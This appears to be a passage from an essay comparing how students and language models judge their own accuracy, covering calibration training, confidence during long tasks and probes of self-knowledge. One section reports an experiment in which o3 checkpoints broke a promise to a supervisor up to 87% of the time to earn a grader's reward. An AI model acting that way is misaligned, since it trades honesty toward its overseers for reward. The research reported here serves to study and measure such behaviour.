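Experience within a single long task gives mixed results too. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models estimated their chance of success after every step of a programming task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. But *Last Step Matters* (2026) found useful changes in confidence near the end of long tasks. Compared with the average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was right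 and 6 points lower when it was wrong. The paper's explanation is that a model's confidence poorly predicts the outcome while the model is still switching between approaches.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) examined what makes models revise their confidence during tasks that involve finding and handling objects in an environment. In 87.5% of cases, a model forecast the same outcome from one report to the next. In those cases, its confidence rose after it reported progress and fell after an explicit error message. False reports of progress also raised its confidence, but less than true ones did. A student who misjudges her first steps in a proof can gain confidence in the same way.

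Reviewing finished work may not help either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether a programming task would succeed, either before anyone had attempted it or after seeing the finished code. GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers predicted success 73% of the time on average, but only 35% of the tasks succeeded. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, although none of the differences was significant. The reviewer was a fresh copy that had not written the code, so its task was more like marking a classmate's exam than remembering one's own.

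When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident about both good and bad code. Claude's confidence fell more on bad code than on good code, though the difference was not significant. Developers therefore can't assume that a model judges itself more accurately after a task than before it. They may have to train it to use what happened during the task.

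### A few dozen results or hundreds of thousands

The models in these studies got far more practice than the students. The students in Foster and colleagues' study predicted 13 exam scores in a semester. For training on factual questions, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions with 32 responses to each, or 640,000 scored responses. Yax and colleagues trained their models for about 100,000 steps on most question sets. On the smaller academic sets, they reached 80,000 steps by going through the same questions eight times.

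Even an attentive student can learn little about her calibration from a few results. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. Over 20 such answers, her observed success rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. She could easily get 14 right and wrongly conclude that she is overconfident. Over 2,000 answers, the standard error is 0.9 points.

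A method that fails with students in a semester may therefore still work for a model. But the practice material matters as well as the amount. Haddara and Rahnev's participants did not discriminate better after 3,500 trials with grids of letters, while ConfTuner improved discrimination in language models with 2,000 questions that offered more to learn from. People can also ignore feedback, whereas a training step changes the model automatically.

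For both models and students, new questions are a better use of extra practice than repeated ones, because Yax and colleagues' models seem to have memorized their results on the questions they repeated. A student who takes the same practice test eight times may likewise learn only to predict her score on that test.

### Labels that go out of date

Training can change what a model knows while teaching it to judge what it knows. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on factual questions rose from 39.7% to 62.1%. Confidence targets based on the model's success rate before training would have been about 22 points too low by the end.

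Yax and colleagues avoided this by never using the trained model to answer questions. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights to predict the original model's accuracy. With the extra weights switched on, the network could no longer answer questions. The training targets stayed correct because the original model did not change. Strictly speaking, though, one version of the model was predicting the accuracy of another. A developer could switch the extra weights on to get a confidence estimate and off to get an answer.

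Reinforcement learning can keep the targets up to date by scoring what the model does now. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies this idea to tasks with many steps. At each step, the model writes its next action and a confidence from 0 to 100 that it will complete the task. The target is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The method does not score each step as right or wrong, because many routes can lead to a solution.

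A record of which questions a student can answer goes out of date as she studies and forgets, just as a model's does when its weights change. Developers can rerun the whole question set after each change without altering the model. A teacher can't retest students as freely, because each test also gives them practice in recalling the material.

### Wanting a good grade and pleasing a grader

Students' predictions of their grades tend to follow the grades they want, and admitting ignorance can hurt their pride. There is no good evidence that language models have self-esteem to protect, but training can still bias their reports of what they know toward whatever earns reward.

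In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they expect a grader to reward when their developers want something else. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

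A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on what it had learned about the grader. The late version had also broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents.

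The experiment did not involve confidence ratings. A model scored by a proper scoring rule against a reliable answer key earns the most reward on average by stating its true probability, so honesty and reward do not conflict. They conflict when the grader makes mistakes or prefers a confident tone. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models rarely express doubt partly because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

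Researchers could adapt the experiment to confidence by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward sounding certain and another that graders reward accurate probabilities, then asking both the same questions. If the two gave equally accurate answers but different confidence ratings, the ratings would partly reflect what each copy believed about its grader. A teacher can leave confidence ratings ungraded, but developers who train with rewards can't, so they need to check whether the ratings stay accurate when the model has reason to believe a grader would reward something else.

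### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Developers can examine a model in ways a teacher cannot examine a student. They can ask it the same question 50 times without it remembering the earlier attempts, and they can read the probabilities behind each answer. But the model may not use this inside information when it judges itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test for this. If a model has privileged access to its own state, it should judge that state better than another model can from the same outside information.

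Comparing a model with another model matters because some questions are hard for almost every model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable by lowering its confidence on questions that look difficult, without knowing anything about itself. Similarly, a student who rates every organic chemistry question as hard would be right about most of her classmates too.

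The first results suggested that models have little self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict which academic questions each of them had answered correctly. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argued in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Overall, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But on factual questions, two models were typically both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. Someone who knew only which questions one model gets right could therefore predict whether the other is right with about 80% accuracy.

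They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activity now did about 5% better than probes of another model's, but in mathematics they did no better. One likely reason is that models store different facts, while any model can detect the features that make a mathematics problem hard.

In the largest test so far, models' predictions of their own accuracy before a task showed very little self-knowledge. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, had 33 models that take both images and text predict their accuracy at tasks such as counting objects, reading text and solving visual mathematics problems. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, predicted 80% on spatial relations and scored 88%, but predicted 82% on visual mathematics and scored 52%.

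When Kim and Moon compared pairs of tasks, the open models' predictions identified the harder one only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. Most open models were overconfident, but some of the strongest commercial models were underconfident, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 points.

The models learned their general level of accuracy from experience, but little else. When given a record of up to 15 marked answers, a model mostly repeated its past success rate. Training a model on its own past accuracy taught it to predict roughly how well it would do on new kinds of task, but not which ones it would do worst on. Training on another model's accuracy worked just as well for picking out the harder tasks.

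Answering questions produced more specific information about each model's abilities. Kim and Moon gave the models five unmarked questions of each kind and averaged the probability that each model assigned to its own answers. They then measured how well this average matched the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, after removing what the other models' accuracy would predict. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the predictions made beforehand. The confidence the models stated in words after each answer showed little of this information. The correlation is weak, but the improvement resembles the benefit students get from trying to recall an answer before judging whether they know it.

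Studies disagree about whether models can predict or explain their own behavior, as opposed to their correctness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when two models were trained on the same data about one model's behavior, the other model predicted that behavior equally well. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior better than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Some of this advantage could come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, though the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length.

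The answer affects who should do the judging in training. In mathematics, developers seem to lose little by using a separate model as the judge, at least when it is as capable as the model that answers. For factual questions, a judge that can read the first model's internal activity has a small advantage. Schools could run a similar test by asking a student and her classmates to predict which questions she will get wrong, then checking whether her predictions are more accurate than theirs.

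### Is the comparison only a metaphor?

Someone could object that these differences don't matter, because a language model has no mind to monitor. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models describes the view that models only reproduce patterns from their training data, including the way people talk about being unsure. Steyvers and Peters note that people are thought to make a separate, second evaluation of their own thinking, which models may not do unless prompted.

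The comparison doesn't require models to feel doubt. Students and models both have to infer whether they are right, using cues such as how easily an answer came to the student or how strongly the model's attempts agree. An outside standard, such as an exam mark or an answer key, can then correct the inference. Researchers already study confidence in animals that can't describe it. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more likely to have made the right choice, much as people report higher confidence in such cases.

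This shared structure would explain why feedback often improves calibration more than discrimination in both students and models. Correcting their confidence ratings gives them no new cue for telling right answers from wrong ones, whether or not they feel doubt.

Similar results can come from different processes. Cash and colleagues found that people and ChatGPT were overconfident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91, but found no significant relationship on the trivia questions. Both may have judged the sketches from the same visible features but drawn on different knowledge for the trivia.

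The structure is also general enough to fit a kitchen thermometer that reads two degrees high, once someone checks it against boiling water. The structure therefore gives developers a reason to try methods that provide better cues or correct how a model uses them, but not to expect gains of the same size as in students or to borrow explanations that depend on pride, boredom or forgetting.
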